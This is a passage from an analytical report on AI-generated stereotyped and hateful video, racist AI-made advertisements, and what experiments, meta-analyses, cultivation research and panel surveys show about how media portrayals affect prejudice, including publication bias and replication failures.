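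These are only the posts CyberWell found, so the sample can show the themes of such content but not how common it is. CyberWell also reports that calls for violence were more than twice as common in this sample as in its general 2025 dataset. AI may not be the reason, because the two datasets have very different mixes of platforms, and copies of one AI-generated song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv make up a significant share of this sample.

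Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts, but often only after large audiences had seen them. The posts that stayed up tended to rely on humour, coded language or stereotypes instead of open threats. Stereotyped portrayals may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining posts than of all the posts originally made.

### Racist advertisements

The evidence on advertising consists of individual incidents. *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) describes two. In July 2026, an AI-generated video promoting the self-improvement app RiseGuide circulated on YouTube. It used racist imagery and mocked accents. Earlier that year, the games publisher Finji accused TikTok of running AI-altered versions of its advertisements that contained racist and sexist content. Finji said it had not approved these versions, and TikTok disputed parts of Finji's account.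 According to the OECD's *Finji Accuses TikTok of Unauthorized, Harmful AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Finji had switched off TikTok's AI advertising tools and learned of the altered versions from users.

Political campaigns have made such advertisements too. OECD's *Georgia Senator Uses AI to Create Islamophobic Campaign Ad, Sparks Backlash* (2026) covers a video by Greg Dolezal, a candidate for lieutenant governor, that falsely warned that Sharia law threatened Georgia.

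All these cases became known because someone complained. Nobody drew a sample of advertisements, so we can't tell whether one AI-made advertisement in a hundred is racist or one in a million. People are also least likely to complain about mild stereotypes, so a thousand advertisements in which every engineer is a man would probably never make the news.

### What nobody measures

The most important missing number is how many stereotyped synthetic clips each person watches in a given period. Thirty million views could come from 30 million people who each saw one clip, or from 300,000 who each saw a hundred. The second case would be much closer to the repeated exposure that critics worry about.

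Automated test accounts cannot measure how much stereotyped synthetic video people see. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used such accounts to imitate users of different ages, and cautions that its findings are an upper bound on what the algorithm can serve, not an estimate of what real users see.

Asking people for their viewing records is more promising. In *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, 100 TikTok users each donated about six months of viewing history. They saw an average of 332 videos a day. Researchers could identify the synthetic clips in such histories and code them for stereotypes. But volunteers may not be typical users, and clips disappear. *SILC* could retrieve information on only 2.65 million of the 3.9 million videos in the histories. Since platforms delete hateful clips, the missing third may well contain a disproportionate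 share of the most demeaning ones.

A second unknown is what synthetic video replaces. Human-made video was already full of stereotypes, and people who watch AI clips usually watch less of something else. Suppose a person sees 300 clips a day, and 100 of them are now synthetic. If one in ten clips of each kind is stereotyped, that person sees 30 stereotyped clips a day, the same as before. The total rises to 40 if the rate among synthetic clips is two in ten, and falls to 25 if it is one in twenty. Nobody has measured the rate for either kind in real feeds. AI clips may also lead people to watch more video overall, which would add to the total even if the rates were equal.

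An experiment could settle much of this. TikTok already lets users choose to see less AI-generated content. If TikTok reduced this content for a random group of users and recorded what they saw instead, researchers could compare the new clips with the ones they replaced.

### The data platforms would have to release

Researchers would need a random sample of views, not just counts of posts or labels, so that a clip with a million views is a million times as likely to appear as a clip with one. The sample would have to include the videos themselves, even those since removed, and each viewer's country and age group. It should also cover human-made video, because researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether synthetic video is replacing it. Platforms should say whether each AI label came from the uploader, data embedded in the file or a detector, and how often each method is wrong.

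Estimating dose would also require platforms to link views by the same person. They could do this without exposing anyone's history by publishing how many users saw no synthetic clips in a month, how many saw one to ten, and so on. Outside researchers could then code a sample of clips from each band for stereotypes. Platforms would also need to release how many times each advertisement ran and to whom, including advertisements they later withdrew.

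Developers also have data on how many clips users download and what the prompts said. Sora's public feed displayed the prompt for each video, so researchers could already use the 3.3 million clips that Coignion and colleagues recorded to measure how often users don't describe the people in a video. That would show how much of what users post is default output.

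## Do brief exposures change viewers' attitudes, and do the findings replicate?

View counts don't measure whether a clip changed anyone's mind. Psychologists and media researchers mostly study that with short experiments. They randomly assign participants to watch either a stereotyped clip or a neutral one, and a few minutes later they measure attitudes towards the stereotyped group. Random assignment should make the two sets of participants equally prejudiced on average at the start, so if their attitudes then differ by more than chance would produce, the clip is the likely cause.

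*Mass Media*, Mutz and Goldman's 2010 review of research on television and prejudice, describes a typical experiment that Ford published in 1997. Some participants watched a comedy sketch that showed Black people as poor, uneducated and prone to crime. Others watched a sketch that featured Black people without the stereotypes. Everyone then read about a student accused of assaulting his roommate, with only circumstantial evidence against him. In some copies the student was called Tyrone, to suggest that he was Black, and in others Todd, to suggest that he was white. People who had seen the stereotyped sketch were more likely to think Tyrone guilty. They judged Todd no differently, so the sketch hadn't simply put them in a harsher mood.

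Mutz and Goldman found five fully randomised experiments that they considered the strongest evidence that media can alter prejudice. Only Ford's tested a harmful portrayal, while the other four tested whether favourable portrayals, such as a sympathetic documentary about a gay politician, reduce prejudice.

The choice of comparison also matters. In another experiment they describe, participants read an essay by a Black student who fitted a stereotype, an essay by one who contradicted it, or a control text. Those who read the stereotyped essay were more inclined than readers of the counter-stereotypic essay to say that Rodney King, whom Los Angeles police officers had beaten, brought the beating on himself. This comparison leaves out the control group, so the counter-stereotypic essay may account for much of the gap.

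### What the pooled studies found

*Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* averages results from 79 cases with 21,857 participants. Mediated contact means encountering members of another group through media instead of in person. Negative portrayals were associated with more prejudice (r = 0.31, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.38) and positive ones with less (r = −0.23, 95% interval −0.29 to −0.17).

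Correlations (r) of 0.31 and 0.23 correspond to d values of about 0.65 and 0.47, which are large effects for a few minutes of viewing. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) gives a median d of 0.37 for social psychology papers. If each negative clip had an effect of 0.65, and the effects lasted and added up, one evening of crime dramas could make a tolerant person deeply prejudiced. That is implausible, so either the effects fade, they don't add up, or the average is too high.

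The experiments in the meta-analysis found stronger effects than the surveys did. Experiments are better evidence of cause, but they also create ideal conditions for an effect. Participants pay attention to a clip chosen to contrast strongly with the alternative, and they answer questions immediately afterwards. Some may guess what the researchers expect. Mutz and Goldman add that experiments make people watch things they might never choose. They are confident that media can change levels of prejudice, but not confident that this happens often in ordinary life.

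The length of the exposure made no significant difference. This fits better with priming, in which a clip brings to mind an association the viewer already had and so affects the next few judgements. If viewers were gradually learning the stereotype from the clip, longer exposures should have had larger effects. However, most laboratory exposures are short, so the studies may not have varied enough in length to reveal a difference.

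A second meta-analysis, by Gaur, covers only negative stereotypes of Black people in the media. It combines 88 effects from 49 studies with 10,215 participants, using a multilevel model to account for the relatedness of results from the same study. The average effect was r = 0.22, or a d of about 0.45, and it was larger for measures that asked people to make a judgement.

The association held in both published and unpublished studies, but this is only limited evidence against publication bias. The unpublished studies that a meta-analyst can find are often dissertations, and null results that nobody wrote up are still missing. Forscher and colleagues' data show that this check can miss bias, since published and unpublished studies gave similar results but other tests on the same literature found signs of it. A more recent synthesis of 155 articles, *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes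 toward ethnic minorities* (2026), found only weak relationships between the tone of media content and attitudes, though they were stronger for negative content than for positive.

### How publication bias inflates an average

Suppose a stereotyped clip increases prejudice by only d = 0.1, and many laboratories test it, each with 50 people per group. The standard error of d, which measures how far results scatter by chance, is then about √(2/50), or 0.2. Roughly two thirds of the studies' estimates will fall between −0.1 and 0.3.

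With 50 people per group, a result has to reach about d = 0.40 to be statistically significant. About 7% of the studies will get there, all of them by overestimating the effect. If journals publish only those studies, the average published effect is

0.1 + 0.2 × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (0.40 − 0.1) / 0.2

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the right of z. The fraction is about 1.9, so the published average is about 0.48, nearly five times the true effect.

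The published average also says very little about what the true effect is:

| True effect (d) | Studies that reach significance | Average published effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.60 |

A meta-analysis of these published studies would find an effect of nearly half a standard deviation even if the clip did nothing. Adding more studies of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. Larger studies would fix this. With 1,570 people per group, about 80% of studies would detect a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and the average published estimate would be about 0.11.

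This example is extreme and can't fully explain the averages above. Gaur's meta-analysis averages about 208 participants per study. With 104 in each group, the same filter would turn a true effect of 0.1 into a published average of about 0.34, still below 0.45. But that average sample size could combine many small experiments with a few large surveys, and researchers can inflate results in other ways too.

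Researchers can mistake noise for an effect when they choose among several analyses after seeing the data. In *Replication of 'Bias in the Flesh'*, one of the researchers behind the original experiment on racial images and stereotypes concedes that he should have reported a simple average of his word-completion items, which was inconclusive. Critics had reanalysed the original data and found significant patterns that contradicted his expectations. Those patterns did not appear in his much larger replication either, which suggests that both he and his critics could find patterns in the same noise.

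Forscher and colleagues found direct evidence of publication bias in research on implicit measures such as the IAT. More precise studies tended to report smaller effects, a common sign that small studies with null results are missing. Non-significant results appeared only about 37% as often as they should have.

### A one-minute clip from a violent game

A recent experiment shows how hard it is to learn much from a small sample. In *The Effects of Violent Video Game Characters' Race on Implicit and Explicit Racial Attitudes*, Mariano, Perman and colleagues (2025) recruited 87 white and 53 Black adults through social media. Each watched a minute of *Grand Theft Auto V* in which either a Black or a white character committed the same violent acts. Participants then took an IAT and answered questions about whether some races are biologically superior.

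Participants who saw the violent Black character had a stronger automatic preference for white people, with an average score of 0.36 compared with 0.14 (d of about 0.42, p = 0.014). Their answers about biological superiority did not differ significantly.

Mariano and colleagues say they chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30. That would take about 350 people. With their 140 participants, the chance is only about 43%, and an observed effect must exceed roughly 0.33 to be significant. So if the true effect were 0.30, every significant result from a study of this size would overstate it.

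The effect on IAT scores was significant among white participants but not among Black participants. The difference between the two effects was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.089), so the results do not show that the groups reacted differently. Mariano and colleagues also call for caution.

There was also no neutral clip, so the violent Black character may have raised participants' bias, or the violent white character may have lowered it. The second possibility is realistic, because in experiments reported in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016), a story about a white attacker and a Black rescuer lowered IAT scores by about half a standard deviation.

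The check on whether viewers had noticed the character's race also looks odd. Their ratings differed between the two clips by only d = 0.42, surprisingly little for such an easy question. The statistics reported for this check (t = −2.49, p = 0.014) are almost identical to those for the IAT result (F = 6.23, equivalent to a t of about 2.50, and p = 0.014), so one of them may be a reporting error.

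### Large preregistered tests

The best-known failures to replicate concern priming. In a 1979 experiment, Srull and Wyer had participants unscramble sentences that were mostly hostile in one condition and mostly neutral in the other. Participants then read about a man named Donald, who behaved ambiguously. Those given mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. When 26 laboratories repeated the experiment with 7,373 participants in a registered replication report, the difference was 0.08 points. Only one laboratory found a significant effect.

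Like Ford's experiment, the replication exposed people to an idea and then asked them to judge someone whose conduct was unclear. But it used word puzzles rather than videos, and it tested judgments of Donald's hostility rather than a stereotype about a group. The replication doesn't refute Ford, but it does mean that one small experiment of this kind is weak evidence.

A second case is closer to media portrayals. Dasgupta and Greenwald reported in 2001 that seeing admired Black people, such as Colin Powell, and notorious white people, such as the murderer Jeffrey Dahmer, reduced automatic preference for white people on the IAT. A team that included Dasgupta later ran seven preregistered experiments on this effect, with 6,953 American volunteers. The first two copied the original closely and found no shift.

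Lai and colleagues did find an immediate effect with similar material, but their participants practised the IAT itself, repeatedly sorting Black faces with good words and white faces with bad ones. Practising a response may have an effect that merely seeing the pictures does not, and people scrolling through videos are only watching.

In *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News*, Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler (2026) gave each of 2,139 people in Germany one real news article, drawn from 638 that mentioned either Turks or Greeks. Software had scored each article by whether the words near the group's name suggested fear, such as "crime" and "risk", or admiration, such as "successful". The researchers preregistered six hypotheses and decided in advance that d = 0.1 was the smallest effect they would treat as mattering in practice.

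Only one hypothesis received full support. People who read more admiring articles rated the group slightly better on traits such as warmth and competence. The effect on how much admiration they felt was marginal, and there was no detectable effect on IAT scores, general sentiment, fear, or willingness to approach the group.

Even the supported result is tiny. Each step up the article scale improved the ratings by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 101, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Müller and colleagues consider this larger than their smallest effect of interest, but a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations would be about 2.2 points, and their published percentages fit a threshold of 0.1 points instead. The difference between the most fearful and the most admiring articles could be larger, depending on how many steps separate them.

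This experiment is a good analogue for default output, because few of the articles would offend anyone on their own and the stereotype is a slight tilt across many of them. It suggests that one exposure to a subtle portrayal has an effect well under d = 0.1. It is less informative about requested content, such as a clip designed to demean a group, which is much closer to Ford's sketch. For portrayals that blatant, the evidence is consistent with an immediate effect anywhere from almost zero to several tenths of a standard deviation.

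### The dispute over violent games

The most heavily tested parallel is the claim that violent video games make players more aggressive. In 2010, the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled studies of more than 130,000 people and found that playing violent games was linked to aggressive behaviour, with an r of about 0.2 in experiments. Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed the same studies in 2017. They found substantial publication bias in the experiments on aggressive behaviour and, after correcting for it, estimated a very small effect. The correlations from surveys held up better, but surveys can't rule out that aggressive people prefer violent games. Anderson and two co-authors replied that their own corrections reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

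Part of the disagreement was about measurement. In many of the experiments, participants could blast an opponent with noise, and researchers used the volume or duration of the blasts to measure aggression. Across the literature, researchers scored the blasts in more than a hundred ways, which left plenty of room to pick a method that showed an effect.

Later studies tried to remove that freedom. In a preregistered survey of about a thousand British teenagers, published in 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no relationship between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour as rated by the teenagers' carers. In a German experiment published the same year, adults who played *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months became no more aggressive than people who played *The Sims 3* or no game at all. That experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, so it could easily have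 missed a small effect.

Results on aggression don't settle the question for prejudice, since a belief about a group may be easier to shift than a habit of behaviour. But the aggression research gives reason for caution about the pooled averages for stereotyped portrayals. Hundreds of aggression studies produced a highly significant average, yet they did not settle whether the experimental effect was big enough to matter.

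### From reaction times to behaviour

Many experiments on stereotyped media, including Mariano and colleagues', find their clearest effects on the IAT. Whether those effects matter depends on whether changing IAT scores changes anything else. Forscher and colleagues examined this using 492 studies with 87,418 participants, in which researchers tried many different ways to change scores on implicit measures.

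Implicit measures changed only slightly. Procedures that directly strengthened an association, roughly as a stereotyped clip would, raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations compared with a neutral procedure, and those that directly weakened one lowered scores by 0.23. Effects on explicit measures, such as questionnaires, were generally smaller, and effects on behaviour were mostly trivial. The exception was a set of six procedures that made people feel threatened, which changed behaviour by 0.39 but had no clear effect on implicit measures.

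The researchers then tested whether the procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit measures, and found no evidence of this. Changes in implicit measures also did not explain changes in questionnaire answers.

This counts against treating a shift in IAT scores as an early sign of discrimination, but it doesn't rule out a connection. Only 63 studies had the data for the behavioural analysis. The IAT is also noisy, which could hide a modest link. In Lai and colleagues' larger experiment, the same people's scores on two occasions correlated at only about 0.25, and even the control group's average fell on the second test.

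### How long the effects last

Almost all these experiments measure attitudes within minutes of exposure. Only 38 samples (about 7%) in Forscher and colleagues' meta-analysis included a measurement after the first session. The review *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* identifies the same weakness in research on contact between groups.

Lai and colleagues ran the most thorough test. In two preregistered experiments with 6,321 non-Black students, they tested nine procedures that had reduced IAT bias in earlier work. The students took the IAT right after the procedure and again, on average, two or three days later. The table gives the reduction in bias for five of the nine procedures, in standard deviations compared with the control group.

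| Procedure | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Story about a white attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| IAT practice with admired Black and notorious white people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Black faces paired with positive words, white faces with negative | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Instructions for faking the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |

All nine interventions worked immediately, but none had a reliable effect at follow-up. How soon students came back made no detectable difference, so most of the fading probably happened within about a day. Explicit racial preferences did not change at either point.

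The last row is a sham procedure, included for comparison, in which the researchers told students to slow down on some parts of the test and speed up on others. This moved scores by one standard deviation, twice as much as any real procedure, presumably without changing anyone's attitudes.

These procedures were designed to reduce bias, whereas a stereotyped clip would increase it, and the two effects may not fade at the same rate. A student who hears an anti-racist story goes back to a world full of stereotypes, which could quickly undo the story's effect but might help sustain the effect of a stereotyped clip. Nobody has run an equally large experiment on increasing bias, partly because it would mean trying to make thousands of people more prejudiced.

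The effects do not always fade. In a German experiment that Mutz and Goldman describe, teenagers watched a talk-show episode with tolerant content about gay people each day for five days. A week after the last episode, they still reported more favourable attitudes than the comparison group. Lai and colleagues counted 22 earlier experiments that looked for lasting change in implicit measures. Nine found it, seven did not, and six had mixed results. Publication bias could have inflated the number of positive results, but five days of viewing may also change attitudes more than a few minutes does.

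### Replies from researchers who expect larger effects

One reply is that the manipulations were too weak. In Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Calvin Lai, a joint first author of the 2019 meta-analysis, says that the studies mostly tested brief interventions on university students and that attitudes would shift if encounters that contradict stereotypes became typical. By the same reasoning, attitudes would worsen if stereotyped encounters became more common.

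This is a fair objection to the conclusion that media have no effect. But anyone who raises it accepts that one short clip does little, which is the claim these experiments test. Weak exposures also don't explain every failure to replicate. When Dasgupta and her colleagues couldn't reproduce the 2001 finding, they checked whether their examples of admired and notorious people had been too mild, and ruled that out.

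Another reply is that the context has changed, so a name or image that carried a strong meaning for American students in 1979 or 2001 may mean little to students today. Lai and colleagues' first experiment used notorious white people such as the mobster John Gotti, with a reminder of what each had done. For the second, they replaced several with more recent figures, such as the fraudster Bernie Madoff, because students might not know the originals.

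Context may well explain some failed replications, but it is a less convincing explanation for the study of Donald, where only one of 26 laboratories found the effect. And if an effect depends on a particular audience in a particular decade, then a comedy sketch from the 1990s is poor evidence about AI-generated clips in 2026, and the old meta-analyses are a much less useful guide.

The hardest reply to test is that people in the control group have already seen the stereotypes. An American adult in a neutral condition has watched years of television that shows certain groups in certain roles, so one more clip may add almost nothing, even if those years had a large effect. Lai and colleagues raise the related possibility that children's implicit preferences stay so stable as they grow up because the messages around them are stable too.

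If that is right, a single-clip experiment will find roughly the same thing whether stereotyped media have shaped people's attitudes over a lifetime or have never influenced them. A larger experiment would measure the effect of one more clip very precisely but would not tell those two possibilities apart.

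## Does exposure over years change beliefs and attitudes?

In the 1970s, long before AI video, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues built a research programme around the idea that years of television have already shaped everyone in the control group. Their cultivation theory holds that long exposure to a medium's repeated patterns shapes what people believe about the world. Gerbner was interested mainly in what most television shows had in common, such as how often characters commit crimes and who their victims are.

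### Heavy and light viewers

Cultivation research has two steps. Researchers first do a content analysis, counting who and what appears in a sample of programmes, much as auditors now count the people in generated clips. From this they work out the "television answer" to a question, the answer someone would give if the real world were like television. They then survey the public and compare the answers of heavy and light television viewers. If 50% of heavy viewers and 40% of comparable light viewers give the television answer, the "cultivation differential" is 10 percentage points.

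A First Look, a companion website to a communication textbook, summarises two of the main findings. Heavy viewers thought 5% of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, which Gerbner called the "mean world syndrome".

The first finding is about how common something is, which researchers can check against employment records, and the second is about a general outlook. Neither finding is about attitudes towards a particular group, so neither shows that television shifts prejudice.

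The same coverage may also affect readers' beliefs differently depending on their existing attitudes. *Newspaper Salience and Majority Members' Perceptions* (2025) matched Dutch newspapers' coverage of ethnic discrimination with their readers' views on how common it is. The relationship between the two depended on readers' attitudes towards minorities. Readers with positive or neutral attitudes thought discrimination was more common if their newspaper covered it more often.

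### Fifty years of small correlations

*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples, going back to the 1970s. The overall correlation between watching television and holding beliefs that match what it portrays was 0.107. An earlier meta-analysis of the first 20 years of research on cultivation theory had found 0.09.

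A correlation of 0.107 is equivalent to a d of about 0.22. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53% of the heavier-viewing half hold the belief more strongly than the median person, compared with 47% of the lighter-viewing half.

The average correlation was similar across decades and many kinds of study. Hermann and colleagues take this as evidence of an enduring relationship between television's messages and viewers' ideas about reality. The consistency makes it unlikely that the correlation is a fluke, but it doesn't show that television causes the beliefs, because a stable confounder also produces a stable correlation. For example, if people with less education have watched more television and been more fearful of crime in every decade since 1970, viewing and fear will have correlated in every decade even if television didn't cause the fear.

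Smaller samples also produced larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The researchers who ran the meta-analysis are not neutral about the theory, since Morgan was already publishing with Gerbner in 1979. The average may still be right, but a reanalysis by sceptics would be useful, as one was for research on violent games.

The measurements also have problems. *Cultivation Theory and Research* (Potter, 1994) found that researchers had always relied on people's own reports of their viewing and had never observed it directly. Few had measured the same people more than once. When one pair of researchers compared viewing diaries with a simple four-point scale, the two measures agreed poorly for every type of programme except cartoons, where the correlation was still only 0.46.

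Potter also criticised researchers for sorting viewers into groups when they already had the number of hours. Someone who watched three hours a day was a heavy viewer in one study and a medium viewer in two others. In a fourth, 20 hours a week, just under three hours a day, counted as "excessive". The cutoffs sometimes changed between analyses in a single article, so researchers can choose where to set them, just as aggression researchers can choose how to score noise blasts.

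Flexible categories tend to inflate the estimate, while random errors in reported viewing shrink it. If only half the variation in reported viewing and 70% of the variation in measured beliefs were real, an observed correlation of 0.107 would imply a true correlation of 0.107 / √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.18. This correction would not resolve the doubts about what causes the correlation.

### The 2026 meta-analysis of attitudes to minorities

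*Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities*, which Jan-Willem Simons, Eva Jaspers and Frank van Tubergen published in January 2026, addresses prejudice more directly. It combines 1,587 effect sizes from 155 articles published between 2010 and 2022, covering about 350,000 respondents. The researchers separated three factors that earlier work had often combined: how much media people consume, how prominently the media cover minorities, and how favourably the media portray them.

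The research found no significant relationship between total media consumption and attitudes to ethnic minorities. More prominent coverage had a weak relationship with negative attitudes to immigration, but none with attitudes to the minorities. Prominent coverage may persuade people that immigration is a problem without changing what they think of immigrants.

How favourably the media portrayed a group was only weakly related to attitudes, and the link was stronger for negative portrayals than for positive ones. If that difference is causal, one flattering portrayal would not fully offset a demeaning one.

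The tone of an evaluation was related to attitudes when it came from members of the minority, but not when it came from members of the majority. This may be relevant to fabricated clips such as the food-benefits videos, in which a fictional Black woman boasts about fraud. To a viewer who believes the clip, the damaging evidence comes from a member of the group. The same accusation from a white commentator would come from the majority, whose evaluations showed no such relationship. The articles predate today's video generators, so this is a hypothesis to test.

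### Why the two averages differ

One meta-analysis finds a small correlation for television viewing, and the other finds none for media consumption. This may be partly because they cover different outcomes. The cultivation average includes many kinds of beliefs about society, while Simons and colleagues looked only at attitudes to ethnic minorities and immigration. Both results could be right if television readily shifts people's estimates of how common something is but rarely changes how they feel about a group.

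Total consumption also lumps together very different content. *Public television and anti-immigrant sentiments in Europe* warns that entertainment television can relate to attitudes quite differently from other kinds. Suppose watching one channel increases hostility to immigrants and watching another reduces it. If the two audiences are equally large and the effects equally strong, hostility will show no correlation with total viewing.

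Something similar can happen with a single channel. Gerbner's group argued that heavy television viewing brings people from different backgrounds closer to the same middle-of-the-road views, an effect they called mainstreaming. Television might then make very tolerant people less tolerant and very prejudiced people less prejudiced, with little change in the average. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure*, Daniel Romer calls mainstreaming a very important feature of cultivation theory that researchers in the field have yet to appreciate fully.

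The difference in period may also matter, since all of the articles in the 2026 meta-analysis date from 2010 or later. In Hermann and colleagues' television data, overall viewing predicted beliefs better than viewing of particular genres did, but its effect weakened over time. Hours of viewing were a reasonable guide to what someone had seen when a country had a few channels, but became a worse one as channels multiplied.

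A non-significant average could still reflect a small relationship in either direction, so the two results may differ less than they seem to. For stereotyped media, the more useful finding is that what people watch predicts their attitudes to minorities better than how much they watch.

### Who chooses to watch

Even a correlation with specific content may not reflect an effect of that content. People who already dislike a group may choose programmes that portray it badly. Schemer (2013), in *Media Effects on Racial Attitudes*, cites studies that found this. Prejudice can also affect what people watch, and the viewing can then reinforce the prejudice. *News media impact on sociopolitical attitudes* describes this as a "spiral".

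A shared cause can also make television viewing correlate with fear of crime. In an invented example, education correlates with viewing at −0.35 and with fear at −0.30. Even if television has no effect and nothing else connects viewing and fear, they will still correlate at (−0.35) × (−0.30), or 0.105, which is almost exactly the average correlation in cultivation studies.

Researchers usually respond by adjusting for education statistically. This would remove the correlation in this example if education were measured perfectly, but years of schooling is an imperfect measure. If only 70% of the variation in that measure reflects real differences in education, a correlation of about 0.03 remains after the adjustment. Several imperfectly measured causes could together leave a larger correlation.

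Comparing attitudes to different groups can help show whether people who follow more news are hostile to one group or to minorities in general. In a New Zealand survey, *News exposure predicts anti-Muslim prejudice*, people who followed more news were more prejudiced against Muslims, but their attitudes to Asians were not reliably different. Most Muslims in New Zealand are Asian. If people who followed more news were more hostile to minorities in general, they should have been colder towards Asians too. However, people who were already worried about Muslims might follow the news more closely for that reason.

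*Effects of Long-Term Exposure to News Stereotypes on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Arendt and Northup, 2015) illustrates the limits of a survey. The study asked people once about their usual news habits and measured their attitudes in the same session, so despite its title, it did not follow anyone over time.

The first study involved 316 American students and excluded Black students from the analysis. Earlier content analyses had shown that local television news overrepresented Black people as criminals. Students who watched more local news had a stronger automatic preference for white people on the IAT (p = 0.048), after adjustment for age, gender and how strongly they valued being unprejudiced. Based on the sample averages, each additional standard deviation of viewing was associated with about 0.13 standard deviations more bias. Viewing had no significant overall relationship with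 how warmly students said they felt towards Black people.

The second study, of 489 students in Austria, looked at a tabloid that overrepresented foreigners as criminals. Reading it was unrelated to IAT scores. Arendt and Northup suspected that the paper would affect only people who read the crime stories, so they ran a third study with 470 participants. Among those who nearly always read the crime stories, heavier readers of the paper had more bias (p = 0.04).

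Testing an explanation in a new study is much better than searching the old data for a subgroup. Still, both positive results only just reached statistical significance, and readers who seek out stories about foreign criminals may do so because they already distrust foreigners. Arendt and Northup say their data do not allow causal conclusions.

They also argue that news affects stated attitudes indirectly, by first changing automatic ones. This part of their argument is weak. Their surveys show that the two kinds of attitude are correlated, but Forscher and colleagues' experiments found no evidence that changing automatic associations changes what people say about a group.

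Statistical adjustment can also remove part of the effect a study is trying to measure. Arendt and Northup point out that stereotyped news might make people care less about being unprejudiced. If so, adjusting for how much people care about this hides some of the harm.

### Following the same people

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, which makes it possible to ask whether exposure predicts a later change in attitude. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

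prejudice now = a × prejudice before + b × exposure in between + other influences

Here b measures how much more prejudiced people with greater exposure became than people with less exposure who started at the same level of prejudice. This deals with the most obvious form of reverse causation, because the equation controls for initial prejudice.

Schemer used this approach during the campaign for a 2006 Swiss referendum on tightening the asylum law. In 727 news stories, coders found 618 statements that portrayed asylum seekers negatively, for instance as criminals or welfare cheats, and 511 that portrayed them positively. Interviewers surveyed voters three times between July and September. Schemer then estimated how many negative and positive statements each voter had encountered, based on the newspapers and news programmes they said they used.

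People exposed to more negative statements became more prejudiced, and those exposed to more positive ones became less so. Fifty additional negative statements would raise prejudice by about 0.2 points on a 1-to-5 scale, and 50 additional positive ones would lower it by about 0.1. Adding exposure to the model increased the share of variation in prejudice that it explained only slightly, from about 65% to 66%.

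This is better evidence than a one-off survey, but errors in measuring the starting attitude can create a false effect. Suppose readers of a hostile newspaper are half a standard deviation more prejudiced than other people and nobody's views change. If 78% of the variation in first questionnaire scores reflects real differences in attitude, readers and non-readers with the same first score will still differ by an average of (1 − 0.78) × 0.5, or 0.11 standard deviations, and that gap would be mistaken for an effect of the newspaper. Schemer's questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.78, and the effect at issue is roughly as large as this gap.

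An earlier panel study, reported by Vergeer, Lubbers and Scheepers in 2000, had a different result. Readers of a newspaper with negative coverage of minorities felt more threatened by minorities, but reading it did not predict any increase in that feeling over time. This pattern is consistent with people who already felt threatened choosing that newspaper.

Bobba, Miniati and Crocetti (2024), in *When ethnic minorities hit the headlines*, tracked 962 Italian teenagers from the spring to the autumn of 2022 and analysed a national newspaper's coverage of minorities. The amount of coverage didn't matter. Negative news was associated with more negative beliefs about minorities and positive news with fewer, but neither was related to how much the teenagers liked minorities. This supports distinguishing beliefs from feelings, at least over a few months.

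Cultivation theory is about exposure over many years, but few studies cover such a long period. *Mass Media and Concerns about Immigration in Germany* (Czymara, 2018) is an exception, with data on 25,000 people from 2001 to 2015. People were more likely to be concerned about immigration in years when the German media discussed it heavily. The study compares each person with themselves at different times, so lasting differences between people, such as upbringing or temperament, can't explain this result. But more was often happening in those years, and the events could have worried people even without the coverage. The study also measured the amount of coverage, not whether it was stereotyped.

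Many panel studies don't separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. Friehs, Bracegirdle and colleagues criticize a common model in research on personal contact between groups for this reason in *The between-person and within-person effects of intergroup contact on outgroup attitudes*. The criticism also applies to media research. If someone always watches hostile news and is always prejudiced, their data can't show what would happen if they stopped watching.

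### Two decades of prime-time television

Another approach is to compare a whole country's television with its attitudes over time. Tukachinsky, Mastro and Yarchi (2015) did this for the United States in *Documenting Portrayals of Race/Ethnicity on Primetime Television over a 20-Year Span*. They coded the 2,575 regular characters in 345 popular shows from 12 television seasons between 1987 and 2009. They then linked these portrayals to six national election surveys from 1988 to 2008, in which 5,262 white Americans rated how warmly they felt towards Black people and Latinos from 0 to 100.

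Latinos made up 3.3% of the characters in 2007–2009, although they were more than 16% of the population by 2010. Almost a quarter of Latino characters were highly sexualised, compared with 8% of Black characters. The table shows the estimated change in white respondents' warmth, in points, for each additional character of a given type, holding the other types constant.

| Additional character | Warmth towards Black people | Warmth towards Latinos |
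|---|---|---|
| Any regular character from the group | +1.07 | −6.35 (not significant) |
| Good and likable | −1.00 | +0.25 (not significant) |
| High social or professional status | +1.01 | +9.36 |
| Highly sexualised | −1.17 | −11.45 |

Tukachinsky and colleagues conclude that both the number and the quality of minority characters contribute to white Americans' attitudes. They included the season before each survey to make it more plausible that the portrayals came before the attitudes. The estimates for status and sexualisation fit the idea that stereotyped portrayals do harm.

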